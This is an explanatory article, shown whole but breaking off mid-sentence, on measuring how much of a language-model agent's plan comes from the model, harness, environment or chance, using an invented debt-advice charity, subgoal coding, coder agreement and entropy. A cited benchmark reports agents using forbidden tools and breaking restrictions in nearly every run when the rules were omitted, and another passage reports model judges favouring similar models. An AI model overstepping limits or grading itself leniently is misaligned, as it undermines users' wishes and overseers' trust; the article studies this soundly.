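# Measuring how much of an agent's plan comes from the model rather than the instruction

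## What a broad instruction leaves the agent to decide

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing actions, running them through software tools and reading the results. Instructions often give the agent little more than an aim, so it has to come up with intermediate aims itself. Only some of these follow from the instruction, and anyone who wants to learn what the model tends to aim at has to distinguish them from the rest.

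Take an invented case. The director of a charity that gives free debt advice in one town types a single line to an agent: "Increase the reach of our small charity." The agent can use the charity's website, its mailing list and its shared folder. One plan it might produce:

- rewrite the website so that it ranks higher in searches
- post on social media three times a week
- offer the local newspaper a story about a former client

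And another:

- translate the advice leaflets into the two other languages most common in the town
- open a Saturday session at a library in the neighbouring town
- train six volunteers as advisers

Both plans are sensible, and they share no subgoals. The director's sentence fits both because "reach" can mean how many people have heard of the charity, as in the website plan, or how many people it helps, as in the leaflet plan.

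That sentence is a mandate, an instruction broad enough that many different plans would satisfy it. A plan is the set of aims the agent adopts to carry out the mandate, together with the steps towards them. Each intermediate aim is a subgoal. Goal content is what a plan aims at, regardless of how the aim is worded or how well the agent pursues it. For example, "grow our online following" and "get more people to follow our accounts" have the same goal content, and so do a good leaflet translation and a bad one.

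### Models, harnesses and runs

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The number of possible continuations multiplies with each token. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one occasion to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but many still make sense.

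Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the picking is. If candidate token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the software picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the agent has written "First, contact the local" and only two next words are possible, "newspaper" with a score of 2 and "library" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "newspaper" with a probability of 73% and "library" with 27%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, to 62% and 38%, while lowering it to 0.5 moves them further apart, to 88% and 12%. The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

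A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that makes it an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what this software controls, including what text the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its notes and when it may stop. Part of what the model sees is the system prompt, standing instructions that the product's makers place before anything the user types. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. So "the model planned a newsletter" always describes what a model did inside a particular harness.

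A run is one execution of the agent, from receiving the mandate to stopping. Two runs on the same mandate can diverge because of a single token. If the software happens to pick "newspaper", the agent may search for the editor's address, find that a community supplement closes on Friday and plan the week around that deadline. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not always remove the difference. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed reproduces a run only if the model, its input, the method of picking tokens and the numerical conditions on the server also stay the same, and customers of a hosted model usually cannot control the server's numerical conditions.

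### Five places a plan's content can come from

A plan's content can come from the mandate, the harness, facts the agent finds in its environment, tendencies the model learned in training, and chance.

In the charity case, the mandate contributes little to the plan. It sets reach as the aim, so a plan devoted to cutting the electricity bill would not fit, and the word "small" probably excludes a national television campaign.

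The harness can contribute a lot to a plan without the director knowing. If the system prompt tells the model that it is a marketing assistant, and the tools can send email and post to social media but cannot book a room, the Saturday session will rarely appear in a plan, whichever model is used. The harness limits even agents designed to invent their own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes the goals of such an agent as still bounded by its implementation or system prompt, even one as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

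Suppose the agent opens the shared folder and finds a spreadsheet showing that a third of last year's callers live in the neighbouring town. This gives the agent a reason for the Saturday session that isn't in the director's sentence. The reason comes from the environment, but not entirely, because the model chose to open the folder and to treat the spreadsheet as important.

An agent with a trained tendency would add "build a dashboard to track visits, followers and sign-ups" unasked, whatever the charity, the folder or the system prompt. There is decent evidence that models have defaults like this. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a job's requirements, then checked the outputs against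 all twenty. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, which they think is probably because developers train such habits in after the initial training. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all well behind current ones, and the requirements concern single answers rather than an agent's subgoals. The percentages will therefore not carry over to current agents, but the finding that models have strong defaults no prompt mentions very likely will.

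Chance determines whether the model picks "newspaper" or "library" in a given run. Training still influences the choice, because sampling can only select options to which the model already gives some probability. If "contact the newspaper" appears in three runs out of ten, chance determines which plans include it, but the three-in-ten rate is a property of that model in that harness. Small numerical differences on busy servers also count as chance here, while a web page that changed between two runs counts as part of the environment.

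These contributions interact rather than simply adding up. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on tasks whose instructions were partly vague or missing. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. Success rates don't measure the content of an agent's goals, but plans probably show the same kind of dependence. A claim such as "the harness supplied 30% of the plan" may therefore hold for only some models.

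### Why wording alone does not close the gap

A director who dislikes this could write a longer instruction, but that helps only up to a point, because ordinary language leaves things out. Speakers say what they think the listener needs and rely on shared assumptions for the rest, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites Grice in arguing that goals given to an agent in natural language also leave things unsaid.

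People seldom list what ought to stay unchanged, an old worry in AI known as the frame problem. The charity's director does not tell the agent to leave the charity's name alone, keep serving existing clients, avoid emailing the donors every morning and not spend the reserve fund on advertising. These instructions would not occur to her, and if they did, she could keep adding to the list indefinitely. An agent can therefore do exactly what she asked and still change something she assumed it would leave alone.

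A mandate is underspecified when several materially different plans would satisfy it. Underspecification overlaps with ambiguity, but *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) draws a useful distinction between them. Ambiguity is a property of the words, so "reach" has at least two meanings in any setting. Underspecification also depends on what other information the agent has. If the shared folder contains a strategy document that defines reach as households advised per year, the same seven words leave the agent much less to decide. A measure of how open a mandate is therefore means little unless the context is held fixed along with the wording.

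Adding requirements to an instruction can also make a model follow each one less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that performance fell by as much as 19% as the number of requirements grew. Newer models may cope better with long lists, but they can still only guess at requirements that nobody wrote down.

### Open, filled and wanted

Three questions are easy to confuse: how much the instruction left open, how much of that the model filled in, and whether the person wanted what it filled in.

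Openness is a property of the mandate in its context, and in principle one could assess it before any agent runs. The model may not fill in much of an open mandate, because the agent might find the strategy document or ask for clarification, or the harness might supply a house checklist for every new client. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents that receive vague queries, sorts their responses into those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those with no sign that the agent noticed a gap. An agent that states its assumption may fill in as much as one that noticed nothing, but the director can see the stated assumption and object.

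Whether an agent asks for clarification depends partly on the harness. In Huang and colleagues' grid of harnesses and models, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but NullClaw accounts for most of that variation, so the result does not show that harnesses in general matter more.

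The same experiment is most striking on the difference between what the agent fills in and what the user wanted. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and altered versions, one of which leaves out the restrictions, such as limits on which files the agent may open. Huang and colleagues scored every run on whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the restrictions in the complete version.

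| Version of the task | Finished the job | Kept to the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Restrictions left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The omission did not hurt task completion, but no run did what the task's author intended. These failures are not evidence of recklessness, since the agents had no way of knowing most of the rules and the test designers deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. They do show that an agent can fill a gap in its instructions without difficulty, finish the task, and still get the person's wishes wrong every time.

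Scoring of this kind needs a right answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) provides one by varying the wording of the instruction while keeping the correct safe action fixed, across 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software. An evaluator can then separate safe success from acting on the wrong target and from doing more than the task called for. The charity has no such right answer to score against. Its director may have delegated because she had no plan in mind, in which case the plan she "wanted" can only mean one she would approve of when she saw it.

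Some definitions of misaligned behaviour don't suit broad instructions, which leave many choices to the agent. One group of researchers counts an action as misaligned when the agent commits to one of several plausible interpretations without checking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. The rule seems right for payments, but if it were applied to "increase the reach of our small charity", almost every subgoal in the agent's plan would count as misaligned. A model can supply nine tenths of a plan and the user can still be very happy with it, so the amount the model filled in is not a measure of misconduct.

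### Why one plan is not enough

Suppose the director receives the leaflet plan and wants to know who decided on "train six volunteers". The plan's text alone can't settle this, because the step would read the same whatever its source. Perhaps any workable plan for serving more people would include it. Perhaps the system prompt recommends volunteers, or a file in the folder mentions a waiting list of people who offered to help. The model may propose volunteers to every charity, or it may have chosen them by chance this time.

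The transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did, can rule out some possible sources. If the agent never opened the folder and its contents reached it by no other route, the waiting list is not the source. The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out may be misleading, a problem Anwar and colleagues list as open. A model can give a good reason for volunteers whether or not that reason influenced the plan.

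Changing the conditions can help distinguish these explanations. If the volunteers appeared by chance, they should be missing from many repeat runs. If they came from a file, deleting it should remove them. If the habit belongs to one model, another model in the same harness should propose them less often. In a small example of such a comparison, Yang and colleagues replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, and outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when no prompt had asked for that. The prompts were the same, so the change came from the model, which neither version's output alone would have shown. With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate how much uncertainty a mandate leaves (its entropy) and how far knowing the model reduces it (mutual information).

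These comparisons can miss a habit that all the models share, though. If every model on the market added a newsletter to every charity's plan, the newsletter would survive repeat runs, rewording and a change of model, just as it would if the mandate required it. But "increase the reach" doesn't require a newsletter, and three experienced charity directors might each have left it out. To catch a shared habit like that, the comparison has to include plans that weren't written by models.

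## Turning plans into lists of goals that can be compared

Comparing plans requires a rule for deciding when two of them contain the same goal. Matching the wording isn't enough, since "pitch a story to the town's weekly" and "contact the local newspaper" express the same goal but share no important words. Researchers therefore code the plans, which means turning each one into a list of subgoals in a common vocabulary. The coder collects what the agent wrote and did, extracts the subgoals and merges those that mean the same thing. The coder then labels each subgoal as stated (the mandate names it), required (any workable plan would need it) or discretionary (the agent could have left it out or replaced it). A second coder repeats the work as a check. A mistake at any of these steps can create a difference between two models or hide one.

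### Declared and executed plans

An agent usually leaves two records, the plan it writes at the start and the log of its actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two differ. Three open-weight models each wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary agent loop, reading the result of each action before picking the next. The models could see their plans but did not have to follow them. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation, software repairs and two sets of website tasks. A rule-based checker passed a run only if it could match every checkable step of the plan to an action, in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

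Oota and colleagues summarise the pass rate as 22–45% for the chores, the repairs and one of the website sets, though one model reached only 12% on the repairs. On the other website set, the rates ranged from 42% to 68%. Longer plans passed less often. On the chores, 37–50% of plans with four or five steps passed, compared with 5–21% of those with six or seven.

These figures probably exaggerate how often agents abandon their goals, because a run that completes every step in a different order also fails. The log can also omit goals that the agent planned but never reached. In one published trace, the agent planned to heat a tomato and put it in the bin, but after twenty actions it was still at the microwave. A coder with only the log would not know that the plan included the bin.

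A coder should therefore keep two separate lists, one of the subgoals the agent declares in its plan and one of the subgoals the log shows it attempting. Claims about what the agent pursues should rest on the attempted subgoals, whether or not they succeeded, because an agent can write an aim into a plan without ever acting on it. Comparing the lists shows which declared aims the agent dropped and which aims it took up without declaring them. If the agent writes a plan but never acts, the results describe only what the model proposes.

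### Extracting the subgoals

Extracting subgoals from a written plan mostly means splitting sentences that contain two aims. Extracting them from logs is harder, because a single click rarely has a purpose of its own. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this for recordings of people and agents doing the same 16 office tasks. Software first cuts each recording wherever the screen changes sharply. A language model then rejoins neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose and describes the subgoal of each resulting piece. For example, it merges widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders into "apply formatting to data sheet". The model also groups these subgoals under broader ones to form a hierarchy.

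*Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, includes instructions for extracting "what the actor is trying to accomplish, not the computer use actions". This is the right thing to extract, but some of the example labels, such as "seek information", are too general for comparing goals. That label would apply both when the charity's agent looks up the newspaper's deadline and when it finds out which languages people in the town speak. *Kolab* calls for more specific labels where the context supports them, and here the label should also include the purpose, as in "find out which languages residents speak, to translate the leaflets".

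A model that extracts subgoals may also repeat the user's instruction instead of describing what the agent did. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent made up five data entries and exported them to a spreadsheet, but the extracted step described a script "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", as the user had asked. Errors like this make the instruction look more influential than it was. One safeguard is to have a second coder infer the goals from the actions, without seeing the instruction or the agent's commentary.

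### Deciding when two subgoals are the same

The simplest matching method counts shared words. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) used it to audit a planner in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a paper mainly about rewards for training agents. They gave Qwen-2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a simulated world of rooms, keys and doors, and compared its plans with subgoals they had written by hand. A subgoal from the model counted as a match if it contained at least 50% of the content words in a handwritten one. The model's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, against about 3.6 in the handwritten plans. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the handwritten subgoals, and an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan matched none of them.

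The audit counted two thirds of each plan as the model's own additions, but these were presumably more detailed wordings of required steps. Hounwanou and colleagues describe the extra subgoals as wordy, lower-level phrasings, such as "Turn left to face the wall" in place of "go to the key", and turning left is presumably part of reaching the key. This difference in wording also disabled their working agent, which relied on a keyword checker that detected completed subgoals by looking for phrases such as "unlock the door". In three training runs of 30,000 steps each, the checker never recognised a completed subgoal.

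Word overlap also produces false matches. "Contact the local newspaper to cancel our advert" contains every content word of "contact the local newspaper".

Sentence embeddings avoid some of these errors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sentence, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The coder measures how close two lists are and merges the subgoals if they are closer than some threshold. This will probably match "the town's weekly" with "the local newspaper". However, embeddings reflect topic as well as aim, so "recruit more volunteers" and "rely less on volunteers" may also have similar lists. Researchers also disagree about where to set the threshold.

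One way to compare subgoals is to test for entailment. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two subgoals are the same if each entails the other. If only one entails the other, it is the narrower of the two. For example, "translate the leaflets into Polish" entails "translate the leaflets", but not the reverse. The test does not help when one subgoal is only a step towards another, as when an agent turns left to get to a key, because turning left does not entail going to the key.

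In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to apply an entailment test to the actions of repeated runs. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of four other language models on 95–98% of pairs, but matched those of DeBERTa, an older type of model trained for entailment between ordinary sentences, on only 41.6%. The researchers suspect that DeBERTa cannot handle tool calls. That seems right, because GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 29 of 30 pairs.

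Even an accurate test of actions is a poor test of goals, because different actions can serve the same goal. GPT-4.1 classed all 695 sampled pairs of calls to different tools as contradictions. By that standard, emailing the newspaper contradicts phoning it, even if both are meant to pass on the same information. Abichandani and colleagues also compare runs step by step, so a run that books a hotel and then a flight counts as contradicting one that books the flight first.

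The most flexible method is to give a language model the mandate and both plans and have it judge whether two subgoals match. Wang and colleagues matched steps this way and then corrected the matches by hand. But the model's verdict can depend on how the coder words the question, and the model may share the planner's assumptions.

All of these methods compare two subgoals at a time, so their matches may not sort the subgoals into consistent groups. A judge could match "post on social media" with "raise our profile online", and "raise our profile online" with "improve our search ranking", but not match the first with the last. The coder needs a rule for these cases, such as merging a group only if every pair in it matches. The best way to choose a method is to have people label about a hundred pairs, including some with the same aim in different words and some with similar words but different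 aims, and count each method's errors.

### How finely to divide the goals

Even with perfect matching, we still have to decide how broadly to define a goal. Suppose the charity's agent runs ten times, and each plan has one main discretionary subgoal.

| Narrow code | Number of plans | Broad code |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the website's search ranking | 3 | Make the charity better known |
| Post on social media | 2 | Make the charity better known |
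| Get a story into the local newspaper | 2 | Make the charity better known |
| Translate the leaflets | 2 | Help more people |
| Open a Saturday session | 1 | Help more people |

With the narrow codes, the ten plans contain five kinds of goal, and two plans picked at random have the same kind of goal 13% of the time. With the broad codes, they contain two kinds, and two random plans match 53% of the time. A coder could put all ten under "increase reach", but that code only repeats the mandate and would make the agent look perfectly consistent.

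Real data show the same effect. Wang and colleagues found that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps at the top level. One level down, the agents' steps matched those of people who used programming tools 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time. Much of that drop reflects the choice of tools, so comparing at a finer level can measure how the work gets done more than what it is for. Some of the steps behind the 83.0% probably matched because the instruction listed them. One of the tasks told workers to clean, analyse and visualise some data and then make slides.

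There is no single correct level. A sensible choice for the charity is the level at which the director would call two plans different. The coder should choose it before learning which model wrote which plan. Reporting the result one level up and one level down as well shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Why required subgoals need their own label

If the director had written "increase our reach and start a newsletter", the newsletter would be a stated subgoal. Required subgoals are harder to identify because nobody has written them down. Research on automated planning, which deals with formally defined actions and goals, has a close equivalent called a landmark. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a landmark as something that must be true at some point on any path to a solution. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) separates out trivial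 landmarks, which are already part of the starting state or the goal. For an agent crossing a house, arriving at the destination is a trivial landmark, while passing through a square that every route crosses is a non-trivial one. Stated subgoals are like the landmarks contained in the goal, and required subgoals are like the non-trivial landmarks.

Getting money or access is the most important example. Nearly any plan for helping more people costs money, and nearly any plan for the website needs a login, so we learn little about the models if all their plans include "raise funds" and "get access to the website". We learn more if an agent tries to raise £50,000 for leaflets that cost £500, or asks for the password to every account when it needs only one. The coder should record the excess as a separate discretionary subgoal.

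Required subgoals also inflate the similarity between plans. Suppose two plans have six subgoals each. Four are required and appear in both plans, and the other two are discretionary and differ. The plans share four of their eight distinct subgoals, which looks like substantial agreement, even though they share none of the subgoals that the agents were free to choose.

A discretionary subgoal may still have come from the system prompt or the shared folder, so the coder should note any place where the agent could have read it.

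### Testing whether a subgoal is required

Deleting a subgoal and checking whether the plan still works shows whether that particular plan needs it, but the required label means that every workable plan needs it. A plan built around the Saturday session needs "Book a room at the library", for example, but the website plan never mentions a library, so the subgoal isn't required. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a set of planning questions for language models, calls the deletion test justification and treats it separately from landmarks, which every workable plan must reach.

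Dependencies between steps also complicate the removal test. If the coder deletes only the room booking, the plan still includes advertising a session that has nowhere to meet, so the booking looks necessary. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes a better procedure, which removes a step and all the later steps that depend on it, then checks whether the remaining plan still achieves its goal. If the charity's plan still increases its reach without the whole Saturday session, none of those steps was required.

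A stronger test forbids the subgoal and asks for a new plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) does this to answer users who ask why a plan contains a certain action. In one of its examples, a plan without the action exists but takes longer. With the charity, a coder could add "do not use volunteers" and run the agent again. A good new plan would show that volunteers are discretionary, and a much worse one would show what the charity gives up without them. If the agent finds no plan at all, the evidence is weaker, because a better planner might have found one. (Removing part of the instruction, to see whether the agent can guess it, is a separate technique.)

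Showing that a subgoal is not required is much easier than showing that it is, because one workable plan without it is enough. Kokel and colleagues use this to find facts that are not landmarks. Proving that something is a landmark means ruling out every plan without it, which can be very hard to compute even in a formal puzzle. Nobody can list all the plans open to a charity, so calling one of its subgoals "required" always means that nobody has found a workable plan without it.

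For this reason, the search for counterexamples should include plans that experienced charity directors write from the same mandate without seeing the agent's plan. The coder should also ask the directors what they left out, because people omit steps they consider obvious, such as logging in to the website. A subgoal that appears in every human plan may still be a convention of the trade, since the workflows of people working without AI matched each other at 84.0% in Wang and colleagues' study.

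### Checking agreement between coders

All of these decisions, including whether a subgoal is required or discretionary, involve judgement, so a second person should independently code at least a sample of the plans without knowing which model produced them.

| | Second coder: required | Second coder: discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: required | 5 | 5 |
| First coder: discretionary | 5 | 35 |

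They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But both use "discretionary" for 80% of subgoals, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. The expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieve. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

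$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both coders had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Oota and colleagues had two people judge whether 100 of the runs on household chores had kept to the declared plan. The two agreed on 71% of the runs, with a kappa of only 0.35. The rule-based checker agreed with each of them about as closely as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.31 and 0.34. Because people find the question ambiguous, the study's pass rates are rough. Wang and colleagues found closer agreement between a model's quality ratings and human judgement, with a kappa of 0.64 on whether the actions fitted the extracted subgoal and 0.78 on whether neighbouring steps were distinct.

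Kappa applies only when both coders label the same items. If one finds six subgoals in a plan and the other finds nine, they should first report how many subgoals they have in common and then calculate kappa for the labels on those.

### Judges that share the planner's assumptions

Coding thousands of plans by hand is expensive, so language models will probably do most of it, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Even a correlation this low means that the ten judges carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones, by a standard formula for correlated measurements, and the researchers reach the same estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge did better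 than the whole panel, and that panels are poor at reproducing the pattern of disagreement among people. A unanimous panel of models therefore does not settle whether a newsletter is required if human coders would disagree about it.

The errors also tend to favour models that resemble the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.9 between score and similarity. Both results come from questions with right answers. The risk is probably greater for labels such as "required", which have no answer key to expose the error.

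This could hide the defaults that the coding is supposed to find. Suppose a planner always adds a newsletter and the judge has the same default. The judge labels the newsletter as required, the coder sets it aside with the logins and the fundraising, and the comparison leaves out the default that the planner and judge share.

Using a judge from another provider helps somewhat. Oota and colleagues never let a model score its own plans, and they did not pool scores from different judges. In Wang and colleagues' study, one Claude model extracted the subgoals, rated their quality and proposed the matches, and some of the agents also ran on Claude models, so the human checks matter a lot there. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge model agreed with each other more than with human labels, so changing providers is not enough. Hossain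 and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

To decide whether the newsletter should be labelled required, a coder can also ask the judge to write a workable plan without one. A judge asked only "Is the newsletter required?" can repeat the planner's assumption, whereas writing the alternative plan gives a charity director something to read and assess.

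## Measuring in bits how much the instruction settles

Once plans are lists of coded goals, we can judge how much an instruction settles by how many options it leaves and how likely the agent is to take each one. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds another bit, so eight options have 3 bits and sixty-four have 6.

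Suppose the charity's agent could begin with any of 64 subgoals, and the director's instruction, "Increase the reach of our small charity", rules out all but eight. The instruction has then settled 3 of the 6 bits needed to pick a subgoal. Something other than the instruction must settle the remaining 3 before the agent can begin.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Let $G$ be the subgoal an agent chooses and $p(g)$ the probability that it chooses subgoal $g$. The surprisal of a choice is $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}$, which is 1 bit for a choice with a probability of 1/2 and 6 bits for one with a probability of 1/64. Entropy is the average surprisal:

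$$H(G) = \sum_g p(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}.$$

An agent that always begins with the website has an entropy of 0 bits. One that begins with the website in half its runs and with fundraising in the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. The ten invented plans in the coding example have an entropy of 2.25 bits under the narrow codes and 0.88 bits under the broad ones.

Now let $M$ be the model that produced a plan, with the mandate, harness and environment held fixed. $H(G|M)$ is the average entropy of the models' own choices, which is the uncertainty that remains once we know which model ran. Mutual information, $I(G;M)$, is the amount by which knowing the model reduces the uncertainty. Together they make up the entropy of all the runs pooled:

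$$H(G) = I(G;M) + H(G|M).$$

If all the models choose in the same proportions, the mutual information is 0. It cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, so with two models it is at most 1 bit.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, written $D$, measures how far one distribution, $p$, is from another, $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_g p(g) \log_2 \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}.$$

The KL divergence $D(p \| q)$ is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects $q$ when the choices follow $p$. It is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result.

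### What fills the three open bits

Suppose the eight remaining first subgoals are equally acceptable: improve the website, raise funds, recruit volunteers, translate the leaflets, open a Saturday session, contact the newspaper, post on social media, or survey residents. Most plans need money at some point, but they don't have to start with fundraising. We run two models equally often.

| | Website | Fundraising | Volunteers | Each of the other five |
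|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: all equally acceptable | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Model A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both models pooled | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The pooled choices have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Each model picks between two options with equal probability, so $H(G|M)$ is 1 bit. The difference, 0.5 bits, is the mutual information between the model and the choice. Comparing the two models therefore accounts for only 1.5 of the 3 bits that the mandate left open.

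The missing 1.5 bits are the divergence between the pooled choices and the reference distribution $q$, the spread of first subgoals we would expect from the mandate alone. About 1.42 bits come from the five acceptable options that neither model chooses, and the rest comes from both models' tendency to choose fundraising.

The two models' habits can be measured against the same reference. Each model's divergence from $q$ is 2 bits, because it narrows eight options to two. For any set of models, the average of these divergences splits in two:

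$$\text{mean over models of } D(p_M \,\|\, q) = I(G;M) + D(p_{\text{pool}} \,\|\, q).$$

To see why, write the ratio inside the logarithm as a product:

$$\frac{p_M(g)}{q(g)} = \frac{p_M(g)}{p_{\text{pool}}(g)} \times \frac{p_{\text{pool}}(g)}{q(g)}.$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Averaged over the models and their choices, $p_M/p_{\text{pool}}$ gives the mutual information and $p_{\text{pool}}/q$ gives the divergence of the pool from the reference. In the charity example, 2 = 0.5 + 1.5. Adding the chance that remains within each model gives the full account:

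$$3 = \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{both models alike}} + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{depends on the model}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{chance}}.$$

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) derives a more general form of this three-way split, in which the user's unstated intent replaces the model.

We can't find the 1.5 bits by comparing models, however many runs we add. If both models always began with the website, the pooled entropy, the mutual information and the remaining chance would all be 0, even though the models would have settled all 3 bits.

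The size of the shared part also depends on which models are compared. If we add a model C that always begins by translating the leaflets, the shared part falls from 1.5 bits to 1.08 and the part that depends on the model rises from 0.5 to 1.25, even though models A and B have not changed. The shared part also includes anything that came from the harness, such as a system prompt that recommends fundraising.

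The director did not settle the 1 bit of chance, but it would be odd to credit it to the model's aims. An agent that picked its first subgoal by rolling an eight-sided die would have the highest possible entropy here, even though it had no preference among the subgoals. The 2008 information-theoretic account of autonomy by Bertschinger and colleagues similarly counts neither outside control nor randomness as self-determination.

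### Choosing the reference distribution

The 1.5-bit figure assumes that the eight options are equally acceptable. A uniform reference like this is simple, but someone has to list the acceptable first steps, and nobody knows the full list for a real charity. If the coder finds eight more, the mandate leaves 4 bits open instead of 3, and the shared part rises to 2.5 bits even though no agent has behaved differently.

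The reference can also come from people. Suppose 40 charity directors plan from the same mandate. Twenty begin with fundraising, five with the website, five with volunteers, and two with each of the other five options. Much of what the models have in common is also what these experienced directors would do, so the gap between the pool and the reference shrinks to 0.5 bits.

We can get a different kind of reference by running the same agents without the mandate, giving them only a description of the charity and a request for a plan. Suppose half of these plans begin with fundraising, a quarter with the website and a quarter with volunteers, the same proportions as before.

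| Reference distribution | Gap between pool and reference | Depends on the model | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight options, equally likely | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Forty charity directors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Same agents without the mandate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Changing the reference changes the total but not the model and chance parts of the split, which don't involve the reference. With the directors as the reference, the total is 2 bits, while the entropy of the directors' own choices is 2.33 bits. The total is the average surprise at the models' choices for someone who expected the directors' mix. It equals the reference's entropy only in special cases, such as when the reference is uniform.

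The meaning of the gap also depends on the reference. A large gap from a uniform or human reference means that the models share preferences which the mandate does not explain, while a large gap from plans made without the mandate means that the mandate changed what the agents do. The zero in the last row therefore means that the director's sentence made no difference to the pooled first steps, which suggests that the models contributed a great deal to them.

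Human planners seem to be the best baseline for finding habits that all models share. But their baseline includes any conventions of their trade, so a model that copies those conventions looks neutral. Reporting the result against both the human planners and a list of equally weighted options would show how much it depends on the choice of baseline.

If none of the directors begins with the website but a model sometimes does, $q$ is 0 for that option and the divergence is infinite. A common fix is to add a small count to every option before calculating the proportions. The size of that count affects the divergence, so a large divergence that depends on one rare subgoal deserves little trust.

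### Scoring a single output

The director has one plan, not a distribution of plans, and may want to know how much of it came from her. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a ratio for text that a person and a model produce together. If $x$ is the person's input and $y$ the output, then

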